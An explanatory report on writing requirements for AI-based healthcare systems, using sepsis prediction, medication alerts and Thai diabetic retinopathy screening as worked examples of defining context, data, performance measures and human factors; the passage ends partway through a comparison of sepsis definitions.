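# Requirements engineering for AI-based healthcare systems: context, data, performance and human factors

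## What is a requirement when a system's behaviour is learned from data?

Requirements engineering is the branch of software and systems engineering concerned with what a system has to do. Its practitioners find out what people need from a planned system, write those needs down in a testable form, and keep that record valid as circumstances change. According to *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025), the aim is to understand what stakeholders want and to lower the risk of delivering a system that does not provide it. Stakeholders are the people and organisations that influence a system's requirements or are affected by the system. For a hospital program, they include nurses, doctors, pharmacists, patients and the managers who pay for it.

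For testing, a requirement is a statement of what a system must do, or how well, that is precise enough to check. "The system shall alert the pharmacist when an adult receives more than 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours" meets this definition, whereas "The system should help staff prescribe safely" is too vague to check.

Programmers traditionally start from requirements and write code that satisfies them. Many newer healthcare systems also contain a machine-learning model, a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past examples instead of one that a programmer wrote to meet requirements. Requirements for these systems are harder to write, and the reasons are easiest to see by comparison with a program that involves no learning.

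### A rule that someone can write in full

An overdose of paracetamol (acetaminophen) can damage the liver, and the drug's product information limits adults to 4 g a day, or 60 mg per kilogram of body weight. The Kantonsspital Aarau, a Swiss hospital, built a program to detect doses above these limits. *Implementation and outcome of an electronic tool for detection of paracetamol overdose* (Cabrera-Diaz, Zaugg and colleagues, 2020) compares the program's alerts during 2017 with a later search of that year's records.

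The first step in such a project is elicitation, which means finding out from people, documents and observation what the system must do. Here the limits came from a document, but other relevant facts were unwritten ward habits. In Aarau, for example, staff could record a dose up to 60 minutes before giving it. *SWEBOK v4*, the IEEE Computer Society's guide to software engineering knowledge, warns that users often leave important information unstated.

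Specification means writing the findings down in a form that can be tested. The Aarau program checked the medication record every five minutes. It raised an alert if a patient's 24-hour total exceeded 4 g or 60 mg/kg, or if two doses were less than four hours apart. A person can work out by hand from the drug chart whether an alert is due.

Verification checks whether the built system meets its specification, which the program did unevenly. It caught 34 of the 39 patients who received more than 5 g in a day, but only 645 (28.3%) of the 2,276 who received between 4 and 5 g. It missed patients mainly because of the early recording. When the program picked up a dose that was still in the future, it left that dose out of the 24-hour total.

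Validation means checking whether the requirements themselves are right. Nurses give regular doses a little before or after the scheduled time, and under a strict four-hour rule or a rolling 24-hour sum, these small differences trigger many false alerts. The program produced 64,921 alerts in the year. More than a third reported a missing body weight, and pharmacists made 532 recommendations to physicians from all the alerts. Fixing the early-recording fault would not have solved this problem, because in these cases the program was following its specification.

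Change management comes last. *SWEBOK v4* describes a process in which someone requests a change, a responsible person or group decides on it, the people affected hear of the decision, and someone tracks the change until it is complete. A change can be needed even when the original work had no fault. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that prompted doctors to offer treatment to smokers who were not already taking a drug to help them quit. The alert relied on a list of drug ingredients that included varenicline. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, the spray entered the hospital's drug database, and the alert stopped firing for smokers who used the spray. One of the researchers noticed the problem only because he saw an advertisement for the spray on Facebook, and editing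 the list fixed it.

Both hospitals had real trouble with simple rules. But in both, staff could point to the faulty line and say what should replace it.

### When examples stand in for the rule

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own organs. About 15 in every 1,000 hospital patients develop it as a complication of care, according to WHO's *Sepsis* (2024). Treatment works best when it starts early. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's international guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), recommends antimicrobial drugs for probable or definite cases, ideally within an hour of recognition, though it rates the supporting evidence as very low in certainty. Hospitals therefore want software that warns staff before anyone has recognised the condition.

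Nobody can write a rule for that software the way the Aarau team wrote theirs. A fast pulse, low blood pressure, fever and confusion are all early signs of sepsis, but *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* points out that each also occurs in many other illnesses. The SCCM guideline calls sepsis a clinical diagnosis that no single test should rule in or out. It recommends several hand-written screening scores, which add up points for abnormal vital signs. These scores are as easy to specify as a dose limit, but they cannot reliably distinguish a septic patient from one who has the same pulse and temperature for a different reason.

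So developers gather the records of past patients, label each patient as septic or not, and have a computer adjust a function until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls the result a learned specification and concludes that a system can behave wrongly even if its code is correct. A tester in Aarau could compare the program with a page of text, but no such page exists for the sepsis model, so the testable statements have to concern the choices that people made around the fitting.

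In a sepsis prediction system, the outcome definition is the computable rule that decides which patients count as having had sepsis. It might rest on a billing code at discharge, or on a blood culture followed by worsening organ function. Experts disagree about the definition, and a model predicts sepsis according to whichever one it was trained on.

Requirements can also apply to the training data. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, recall that early in the Covid-19 pandemic some developers used chest scans of children as their comparison group, so their models learned to distinguish adults from children. A requirement that both groups span the same ages would have exposed the mistake before training. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) proposes writing requirements for data sources, meaning, freshness and quality as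 obligations that a team can test one by one.

Then someone must set the alert threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert, and with it the error rate that the hospital will tolerate. The dose program has a defect if it misses a single 5 g day, but the sepsis model is expected to miss some patients, so it can pass or fail only on its error rate over many patients. One of the four data scientists whom Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* accordingly regarded predictive power as a functional requirement, part of what the system does. Four interviews, none with anyone working in healthcare, are weak evidence. But Vogelsang and Borg seem right that data scientists now make most of these choices, and that the choices depend on knowledge of the field and of what stakeholders need.

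### Four measures from one table

There are several kinds of error rate, and a requirement that specifies the wrong one can be worse than no requirement. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospital patients, 50 develop sepsis. A model gives each patient a score in one of three bands.

| Score | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 38 |
| Medium | 10 | 57 |
| Low | 10 | 855 |
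| Total | 50 | 950 |

Suppose the system raises an alert for every medium or high score. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags (40 of 50, or 80%). *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition for whom it raises no alert (855 of 950, or 90%). Staff on the ward experience the system through its *positive predictive value* (PPV), which data scientists call precision. This is the share of alerts that concern a patient with sepsis (40 of 135, or 30%).

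If the hospital raises the threshold so that only high scores trigger an alert, sensitivity drops to 60%, while specificity rises to 96% and PPV to 44%. The model is unchanged, but there are 57 fewer false alarms and ten more missed patients with sepsis. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile is a value judgement, which measures such as net benefit are meant to make explicit.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in 35,910 of them and ties in 10,260, so the AUROC is (35,910 + 5,130) / 47,500, or 0.86. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. A contract that specifies only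 an AUROC of 0.86 does not determine whether the ward will get 68 alerts or 135.

Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, is misleading when a condition is rare. With the lower threshold, the model classifies 895 of 1,000 patients correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would classify about 950 correctly. PPV depends on how common the condition is, which one of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees said most people do not understand. If the same model is used on a ward where ten patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, with sensitivity still at 80% and specificity at 90%, it raises 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, and PPV falls from 30% to about 7%. A required PPV therefore means little unless the requirement also specifies the patients to whom it applies.

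### The model and the ward around it

These figures all describe the model, but the hospital wants patients with sepsis to get treatment sooner. That depends on what Glinz calls a socio-technical system, one that spans software, hardware, people and organisation. "At the chosen threshold the model shall flag at least 80% of patients who meet the outcome definition" is a requirement on the model. "A clinician shall examine every flagged patient within 30 minutes" is a requirement on the whole system, and retraining the model cannot satisfy it.

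A model's sensitivity can be much higher than the share of patients with sepsis who are examined early. If busy staff follow up half of the 135 alerts and cannot tell which alerts are correct, about 20 of the 50 patients with sepsis (40%) get an early examination, even though the model's sensitivity is still 80%. The SCCM guideline addresses follow-up by suggesting, on low-certainty evidence, a protocol in which a team meets at the bedside after a positive screen to discuss the diagnosis and speed up treatment.

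In Aarau, too, people made up much of the system. A pharmacist spent about half an hour a day reviewing the alerts so that irrelevant ones didn't reach physicians. Physicians accepted 78% of the resulting recommendations for which the outcome was known. The pharmacists did this only from Monday to Friday, so weekend cover is also a requirement, though studying the algorithm would not reveal it.

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) proposes a method for deriving requirements on the data, the model and the whole system together, using failures to look for alternatives. Its worked example comes from autonomous driving, so its value for a hospital is still uncertain.

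### Accurate models that break known rules

A model can meet every target for sensitivity and AUROC and still contradict something people knew before they collected any data. Giunchiglia and colleagues show this for diabetes. A person's chance of developing diabetes within six years cannot be lower than their chance within five, because the six years include the five. This is true by definition, so no clinician needs to confirm it.

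The researchers used data from participants in UK Biobank, a cohort of around 500,000 people, who were at least 40 years old and had no history of diabetes. They described each person by the 18 characteristics used in QDiabetes, an established risk calculator. They then trained a separate model for each horizon from one year to ten, using each of four common techniques. Predicted risk fell at least once as the horizon grew longer for around 20% of patients with logistic regression and random forests, two older and simpler methods, and for over 99% with XGBoost and neural networks. The random forest broke the rule against such falls least often, but it also had the lowest AUROC at five years, so anyone choosing among the four by that score would have rejected it.

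The standard test could not have revealed the problem because AUROC compares different people's predictions at a single horizon, whereas the rule concerns how one person's predictions change across horizons. If every six-year prediction were cut by a fifth, the order of the patients, and therefore the six-year AUROC, would stay the same, but many patients would have a lower predicted risk at six years than at five. Training did not prevent the problem either, because nothing linked the ten separate models.

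The 99% figure is less alarming than it may seem, because it counts every patient whose predicted risk dipped at any point in the ten years, however slightly. Giunchiglia and colleagues expect little direct harm from this fault and worry more about its effect on the trust of doctors who see such numbers. Some model designs guarantee that predicted risk never falls over time, but a developer has a reason to choose one of them only if someone has stated that rule.

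Giunchiglia and colleagues conclude that developers should define requirements before doing anything else, including constructing the dataset. However, *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026), a case study of a public-sector text-classification system, found that most requirements emerged from experiments, model outputs and integration after modelling had started. These positions conflict less than they seem to, partly because Giunchiglia and colleagues allow for revision at every stage, and partly because only some requirements can be known before modelling. A sepsis team, for example, can specify at the outset that predicted risk must not fall as the prediction period lengthens, and that a temperature must produce the same score whether it is recorded in Celsius or Fahrenheit. It has to set the alert threshold later, because the sensitivity it can achieve with a tolerable number of alerts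 depends on data that nobody has yet modelled.

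## Where do the four challenges come from, and do health projects report the same ones?

A sepsis team can settle some requirements at the outset but must leave others until it has seen data, so it needs some idea of which requirements depend on others. Heyn and colleagues (2021), in *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development*, proposed one by sorting the difficulties into four areas: the context in which a system runs, the data it learns from and receives, the definition and monitoring of its performance, and the people who use it. None of the systems they studied were in healthcare, so it is unclear whether people who build or use medical AI would report the same challenges.

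### Three devices and one workshop

Heyn and colleagues were working in two EU-funded projects, one on deep learning in small connected devices and the other on how people interact with automated vehicles. The device project supplied three use cases.

One was a sensor for electrical switchboards, where a switching fault can cause an arc and a circuit breaker has to react as fast as possible. A model in the sensor learns to recognise arcs from infrared, temperature and magnetic readings. But the characteristics of an arc depend on the load and the connected equipment. If components age, or if someone fits an identical sensor in a different switchboard, nobody can guarantee that the model will still detect arcs well enough. The developers fixed the context in which the sensor will work when they chose the training and test data.

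Another was automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when it detects a pedestrian ahead. Carmakers typically require that unwanted braking never occur. A learned detector can't meet that requirement, because even if it meets its accuracy target, it will sometimes detect a pedestrian who isn't there. Drivers also switch the function off, which limits how much safer it makes traffic.

The last, which is the paper's closest example to healthcare, was a smart mirror that recognises faces, gestures and speech. Its makers cannot know whether a buyer will hang it in a home, a hospital or a railway station, which differ in background noise and in how much privacy people expect.

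The four areas come from problems that Heyn and colleagues noticed recurring in talks with the device project's industrial and academic partners. The University of Gothenburg and the company behind the braking case then grouped these problems in one brainstorming workshop. Human factors relate mainly to the vehicle project and the other three areas to the device project. The paper gives neither the number of participants nor a count of how often each problem arose. A workshop like this can't show that the list is complete or that its items matter equally. Heyn and colleagues present the list as a starting point for research, with open questions under each heading.

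### Why context and data come before performance

The more ambitious part of the proposal is that each step depends on the one before. A team first specifies where the system will run and how safe and robust it must be there. This determines what the data must be like, for instance that live data must follow the same probability distribution as the training data. Only then can the team choose performance measures and monitor them, because it must know what to monitor before it can decide how to measure it.

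Heyn and colleagues support this with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning algorithms do equally badly on unseen cases when their performance is averaged over every possible process that might generate the data. An algorithm does well in practice only because someone has made assumptions about the data it will receive, either openly or through the choice of method. Describing the context states those assumptions so that others can check them.

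In the sepsis example, a PPV target means little until the team has named the ward, because PPV varies with how common sepsis is. Monitoring also depends on the ward. If nurses take temperatures hourly on one ward and twice a day on another, a six-hour gap in the readings is a fault only on the first.

It is doubtful, though, that teams can work through the challenges in this order. One data scientist told Vogelsang and Borg that specifying data requirements is useless, because data scientists have to make the most of whatever data exists. Vogelsang and Borg also cite an earlier survey of engineers, which reported that nobody can estimate in advance how accurate such a system can be. A sepsis team might therefore reach the performance stage, find that its records cannot support a useful alert for the whole hospital, and go back to narrow the context to the emergency department. The dependency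 holds as a rule about what a performance figure means, but Heyn and colleagues did not test whether teams that follow it as a sequence build better systems.

### What interviews and literature counts add

Vogelsang and Borg published their interviews two years before the paper by Heyn and colleagues, which does not cite them, so any findings the two papers share were not copied. Two of the four interviewees worked in research, one in the car industry and one in finance. They talked at length about data and performance measures, and agreed that teams have to monitor models in use and retrain them regularly.

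The areas are hard to separate, as one of their stories shows. A client's managers used a data set to monitor the employees who entered it, and the employees entered whatever satisfied the incentive scheme. The model trained on these data looked good in development but was useless in operation. This could be classed as a data problem or a human one. A hospital that labels sepsis from billing codes runs a similar risk, since staff record those codes for payment.

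All the interviewees also brought up law and ethics, which fall outside the four areas. One said he had asked for consent to use 100 characteristics of each person because he expected to need about 20 but did not know which. The legal department then objected to the 80 he was not using. Another pointed out that sex and race, which the law bars from some insurance and hiring decisions, may be essential in a medical system. A requirement about discrimination that suits a bank could therefore do harm in a clinic.

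*How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) draws on a much larger body of material. It is a mapping study, which classifies the publications in a field without trying to settle a particular question. The researchers began with 1,790 search results, screened them down to 93 papers and reached 126 by following references. They found 27 challenges in these papers and sorted them into nine groups. The most common were specifying requirements, explainability (making clear to people why a system produced a given output) and the gap between machine-learning engineers and end users.

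This list overlaps with the four areas. Explainability and the gap between engineers and users both belong under human factors, and difficulty with specification runs through all four. Context has its own group, but the discussion of it draws on only three papers, one of them by Heyn and colleagues. The 126 also include Vogelsang and Borg's interviews. Treating the mapping study as independent support for the four areas therefore partly counts the same workshop twice.

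A mapping study also counts what researchers write about, which may not be what troubles developers. Of the 126 papers, 88 had only academic authors, and 74 proposed a solution. A topic can be common because it makes for good papers, while a serious problem goes almost unstudied, as seems to have happened with monitoring. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning-Based AI Systems* (Martins, Campos and colleagues, 2025) compared nine earlier reviews. One of these, covering 32 papers, found only one paper devoted to monitoring, even though the reviewers knew that models can get worse in use. The same review found ten papers that involved people who knew about AI and three that involved experts in the field where the system would run. Two of the nine reviews named autonomous driving and computer vision as the most studied areas, while the 32-paper review put health among its top three.

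### What people in health report

Ouhbi, Levy and colleagues (2026) wrote a commentary that grew out of a panel at REWBAH'25, a workshop on requirements engineering for well-being, ageing and health. Its four themes are collaboration between disciplines, cultural and individual differences, decisions that people and AI make together, and balancing technical progress against sustainability and emotional needs. They do not include data quality or performance monitoring, which are two of the four challenges Heyn and colleagues list.

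The way these themes arose limits what we can conclude from them. Of the twelve participants, seven gave software or requirements engineering among their fields, and none gave medicine or nursing. The organisers had shown them a list of values from the Vienna Manifesto on digital humanism, a 2019 call for people to shape technology around human needs. The list included work across disciplines and human oversight of decisions, so two of the four themes largely repeat it. ChatGPT and Claude then suggested themes from the transcript, and the researchers checked these and chose among them. Sustainability was not on the list, so the participants seem to have raised it themselves, though two of them work on sustainability.

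The participants' stories are more useful than the headings. One participant described a hospital with white doctors and black patients, where the design process had overlooked the grandmothers and uncles the patients relied on for support. Others recalled a European project on technology for older people, in which familiarity with digital tools differed noticeably between north and south.

Interviews come closer to daily practice. In *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026) report on conversations with 55 people in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland, including AI developers, vendors, clinicians, managers and lawyers. One researcher formally coded the material from the 16 people in Rostock. Partners at the other sites compared the results with their own notes, so the findings are weighted towards one German hospital.

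The team used the interviews to draw up eight questions that potential users put to vendors, and all eight fit the four areas. Users ask what the tool is for (context), what data went into it and how the vendor validated it (data), and how good it is and what it adds to the best existing method (performance). They also ask which features drove a result, what the tool's limits are and how someone might misuse it (human factors). The areas are broad enough to cover almost any question about a model, so this match is weaker evidence than it seems, and the problems that fit less neatly are more informative.

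Several of these concern the hospital as an organisation. To protect physicians' time, hospitals leave them out of early development and purchasing, and then receive tools that do not meet everyday needs. Products lack standard interfaces to hospital records. Staff hesitate to spend months evaluating something the hospital may never be able to afford. Responsibility is also unclear. One radiologist assumed that someone responsible had checked every icon on the desktop. Goerss and colleagues think this trust is misplaced, because certification rules are poorly suited to AI and leave much of the quality control to users, many of whom do not know they are responsible for it.

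*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) re-examines interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts concentrated on performance metrics, while the clinicians mainly wanted to know what to do with an output in their own setting and how much weight to give it against their own judgement. One expert suspected that most doctors assume a model's AUROC applies equally to every kind of patient. One clinician said they would enter an unusually fit 80-year-old's age as 70 to see how a more vigorous patient might respond to treatment. That may be sensible medicine, but a developer who later analysed the system's inputs would see the wrong age for that patient. Only 8 of the 26 invited clinicians took part, and they may well be more interested in AI than their colleagues.

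Smaller studies add detail. *Exploring the complex nature of implementation of Artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, based on 13 interviews with clinicians, researchers and governance experts, reports poor collaboration between disciplines and projects that aim to produce knowledge instead of working tools. In *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives*, developers, health professionals and perinatal patients raised issues of data quality, privacy, security, access and liability. The 11 focus group participants in *Societal factors influencing the implementation of AI-driven technologies in (smart) hospitals*, nine of them involved in developing technology, complained of vague rules for AI and hospital computer systems that do not connect.

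Interviews on this scale show which problems people raise, but not how often those problems occur or which ones make projects fail. Case studies that follow a single project, such as the breast-imaging project RadioVal or the cerebral palsy project in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), can show more directly how requirements develop.

### What carries over, and what the list leaves out

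Context is also a challenge in health projects. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a review of published studies, concludes that most AI medical devices learn from the data of one institution or population, which makes their performance elsewhere uncertain. This is the same problem as in the switchboard example. But engineers can agree fairly easily on whether an arc occurred, whereas experts disagree about which patients had sepsis, so a health team has to define the condition as well as the setting.

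Health projects report much the same data challenges, except that hospital records are often scattered across systems and poorly structured. They report performance challenges too, but the sources here offer little support for including monitoring. Little research deals with it, and Goerss and colleagues found uncertainty over who should do it, though neither is a reason to drop it from the list.

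Of the four challenges, human factors has the strongest support and needs the most broadening to fit healthcare. Heyn and colleagues ask whether users will accept a system's decisions and react to them properly. In healthcare, human factors also include clinicians who have no time to help with development, and patients and relatives who may never use the system.

Of the omitted topics, legal duties most deserve their own heading. All four of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees raised legal questions, Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues make law and ethics one of their nine groups, and the subject recurs in the health interviews. Heyn and colleagues mention data protection law only briefly. Responsibility belongs next to legal duties, since a requirement to monitor a model achieves little if nobody is assigned to do it. The hospital's own organisation is only partly omitted. Heyn and colleagues treat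 the development process as an issue that cuts across all four areas, but they mean engineering teams that work in short cycles, not hospital purchasing.

Cultural differences could fit under context or human factors, but a team could work through both headings without asking who looks after the patient at home, so an explicit prompt seems worthwhile. The case for sustainability is weaker because it rests here mainly on the opinions of one panel, although Ouhbi and colleagues note that two prominent frameworks, RE4HCAI and FUTURE-AI, do not explicitly address it either. A hospital that cares about sustainability could set a limit on the energy a model uses per patient, which would be easier to test than most of the requirements discussed so far.

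## How can a team define the setting and the condition the system is meant for?

A health team has to define both the setting where its system will run and the condition it is meant to detect, and a mistake in either can make an accurate model useless.

### Six parts of the operating context

A team can make its description of the operating context checkable by specifying the patients, the site, the equipment, the point in the workflow, the decision that the output supports, and the time period. "For use in hospitals" is too vague to check. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a commercial sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern United States, and provides the details for every row of this table except the decision.

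| Part | Description for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults who arrive through the emergency department or enter the hospital directly, except direct psychiatric admissions and emergency patients who go straight to the labour ward |
| Site | Two large academic hospitals, five community hospitals and two small "critical access" hospitals |
| Equipment | One electronic record system, shared by all nine hospitals, that supplies vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments |
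| Workflow | A new score every 15 minutes while the patient is in the hospital |
| Decision | Whether a nurse should ask a doctor to examine the patient for sepsis now |
| Period | March to August 2024, using a model trained on patients from January to May 2023 |

The decision is hypothetical because this was a silent evaluation, in which the model ran on live data but staff did not see its scores. A hospital that switches the alert on has to fill in that row, because the decision determines how serious an error is. If a nurse responds to an alert by checking the patient, a false alarm wastes a few minutes, but if a doctor responds by starting antibiotics, the patient gets a drug they do not need. A PPV of 20% might be acceptable for the first purpose and far too low for the second.

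*From principles to practice*, a 2026 paper on governing clinical AI, recommends recording a predictive model's eligible population, input variables, version, revalidation rules, target event and how far ahead it predicts. The last two are part of defining the condition. Regulators call a similar description the intended use, and it has legal consequences.

A team could describe the setting and condition in almost endless detail. *Context factors in clinical decision-making* (Schuler, Jung and colleagues, 2025) collects 946 factors from 84 publications and sorts them by whether they describe the patient, the physician, the patient's family, the institution, colleagues or the disease treatment. The review is useful as a prompt for interviews, but no specification could include all 946 factors. It also covers only decisions made by physicians or medical students in their practical year, so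 a team that relied on it to specify a sepsis alert system could overlook the nurses who will receive most of the alerts. A reasonable test for including a factor is whether a change in it could alter the system's performance or what staff should do with its output. By that test, the make of a blood-pressure monitor might matter in some hospitals but not others.

### What the comparison with automated driving offers

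The *operational design domain* of an automated driving system is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. According to *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, these can include restrictions on geography, environment and time of day, as well as the presence or absence of particular road features. The standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* sets out a hierarchy of such conditions and a format for writing them down. Healthcare could also adopt a shared format, which would let hospitals see at once where their wards differ.

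The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* calls for evidence that a vehicle drives safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a driver. If developers cannot show sufficient safety, they may have to narrow the conditions. A team developing a sepsis system can write similar requirements. "The system shall not score patients under 18" sets a boundary. "If the record contains no new vital signs for eight hours, the system shall show that it has no current score" covers a patient who moves outside the defined conditions during the stay.

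The car industry has not fully solved the problem either. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) studied an automotive supplier and found major uncertainty about how to define and document the operating context when several companies share development. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every driving situation, so testers aim to cover the essential scenarios in the original design.

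The comparison fails in three ways. First, a car can disable self-driving in fog or pull over, but a hospital cannot turn away a patient who falls outside the domain. The safe state for that patient is ordinary care, which takes staff time. Staff also need to know which patients the system does not cover. Nurses who have come to rely on alerts may be reassured when none appears for a 17-year-old, even though the system has never scored that patient. Each exclusion therefore needs a second requirement specifying how staff will recognise the excluded patients and who will screen them by other means, such as the hand-written scores that the SCCM guideline recommends.

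Second, staff often cannot tell at the time which side of the boundary a patient is on. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* makes a similar point by contrasting automatic aircraft landing with a medical consultation. A landing has fairly clear criteria for success and inputs that engineers can specify, whereas a doctor who sees a patient with an unexplained illness works out what the problem is during the consultation. A low confidence score reflects doubt about one output and does not establish whether the system suits the case. The paper is mainly about general-purpose generative systems and acknowledges that a system built for one task may have clear limits. A sepsis alert falls in between, because the hospital knows a patient's age on arrival but may not know for hours whether the patient has an infection.

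Third, excluding a hospital's most complicated patients from the system's domain improves the model's measured performance, but it may withdraw help from the people who need it most. The effect is different when a carmaker excludes snow from an automated driving system's domain, because the driver can still drive the car manually.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's early work in Thailand shows that a sensible boundary can cause problems when nobody has planned for the cases outside it. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retinal specialists, for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Most of those people lived at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists typically work, according to *Deep learning versus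 human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019).

Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google had developed a model that could, in principle, give a result in less than ten minutes. The 2019 study tested a deep-learning system of this kind on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them clear enough to grade. That is a fair test of how well a model grades usable photographs, but it doesn't measure how often a busy clinic will produce them.

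Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. They found that the model required better images than the clinics could achieve. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an *MIT Technology Review* article about the study, the developers had designed the model to reject poor images so that its results would be accurate. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients were told to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses believed that the rejected scans showed healthy eyes, and they spent time retaking or editing them. The system also had to upload every image, so slow internet connections held up the queue. At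 one clinic, where patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., staff screened only ten people in the first two hours.

The rejection rule was good design by the standards of automated driving, because the system recognised an input outside its domain and handed the case to a human. But the human was at another clinic, and some patients had no car or could not easily take time off work. The description of the site, equipment and workflow had gaps. Rooms were often too dark and some internet connections were slow. Equipment also varied across the national programme. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists cameras with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a 2026 review, reports that between 8% and 39% of images were rejected in Thailand. If that range reflects differences between clinics, a single national average would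 have hidden the clinics with the highest rejection rates.

The team first changed the study's protocol, without changing the model, so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records before any patient had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). A team could have required this review from the start, along with a requirement such as "In each clinic, using its own camera and room, at least 90% of patients shall receive a result during the visit."

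Eleven clinics are a small sample. Google's own researchers did the fieldwork, but they reported problems with their employer's product, which makes the findings more believable.

Later results suggest that the model itself was accurate. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retinal specialists who checked the same images, and specificity was almost the same. The sites referred 31.5% of patients, which includes people with ungradable images or poor vision, so this figure cannot be compared directly with the share who had the disease.

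Google's system went on to screen 600,000 patients in India. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked about 1% of the photographs, from 45 sites. Sensitivity for the severe forms of the disease was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. Those figures cover the 3,941 patients with gradable photographs and exclude the other 596, or 13% of the sample. The Thai clinics had needed a better plan for patients whose photographs could not be graded. Google announced in *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* that it was licensing the model to partners in India and Thailand, who aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years.

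Accurate screening protects sight only if patients who need treatment reach a specialist, and recent trials have measured how many do. In a Tanzanian trial with 2,378 participants at 24 hospitals, 35.9% of people with retinopathy serious enough for referral attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks of AI-supported screening, compared with 18.2% after standard screening, according to LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a trial in Rwanda that raised attendance from 39.6% to 51.5% by giving patients AI-supported results immediately instead of making them wait for a human grader. These trials are stronger evidence for fast results in general than for any particular product. Even with AI, nearly two thirds of the Tanzanian patients who needed a specialist did not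 see one within eight weeks, so a requirement that covered only the screening result would have missed most of the remaining problem.

### Three definitions of sepsis

In the eye clinics, specialists could largely agree on what a photograph showed. A sepsis team has no equivalent evidence, so it must rely on its definition of the outcome. Three definitions of sepsis are in common use in the United States, each for a different purpose.

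*Sepsis-3*, a 2016 international consensus definition, is the usual choice for research and training models. Its designers wanted to predict which patients with a suspected infection would fare badly. In the version that Dutta and colleagues used, sepsis begins when a clinician takes a culture (a sample to test for microbes) or gives antibiotics.

*SEP-1* comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the main public insurance programmes. Hospitals must use it to report the quality of their sepsis care. It relies on an older set of warning signs, such as a fast pulse or an abnormal temperature, and defines the onset of sepsis as the moment when at least two of these signs occur together with organ dysfunction.

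The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed the *Adult Sepsis Event* (ASE) to count sepsis cases consistently. It requires organ dysfunction and a sustained course of antibiotics, so it excludes patients whose doctors stop the drugs after ruling out an infection. When checked against reviews of medical records, the infection criteria in Sepsis-3 identify more of the true infections than those in ASE, but they also include more patients without one. A proposed national measure of hospital mortality is based on ASE.

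Earlier studies of sepsis models used different definitions in different hospitals, so readers could not tell whether the definition or the hospital explained a difference in results. Dutta and colleagues kept the model and the patients the same and changed only the definition. They used version 2 of the Early Detection of Sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. The hospital group had trained it on about 250,000 of its own visits, using the Sepsis-3 definition for the outcome. They tested it on 198,494 later visits.

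| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

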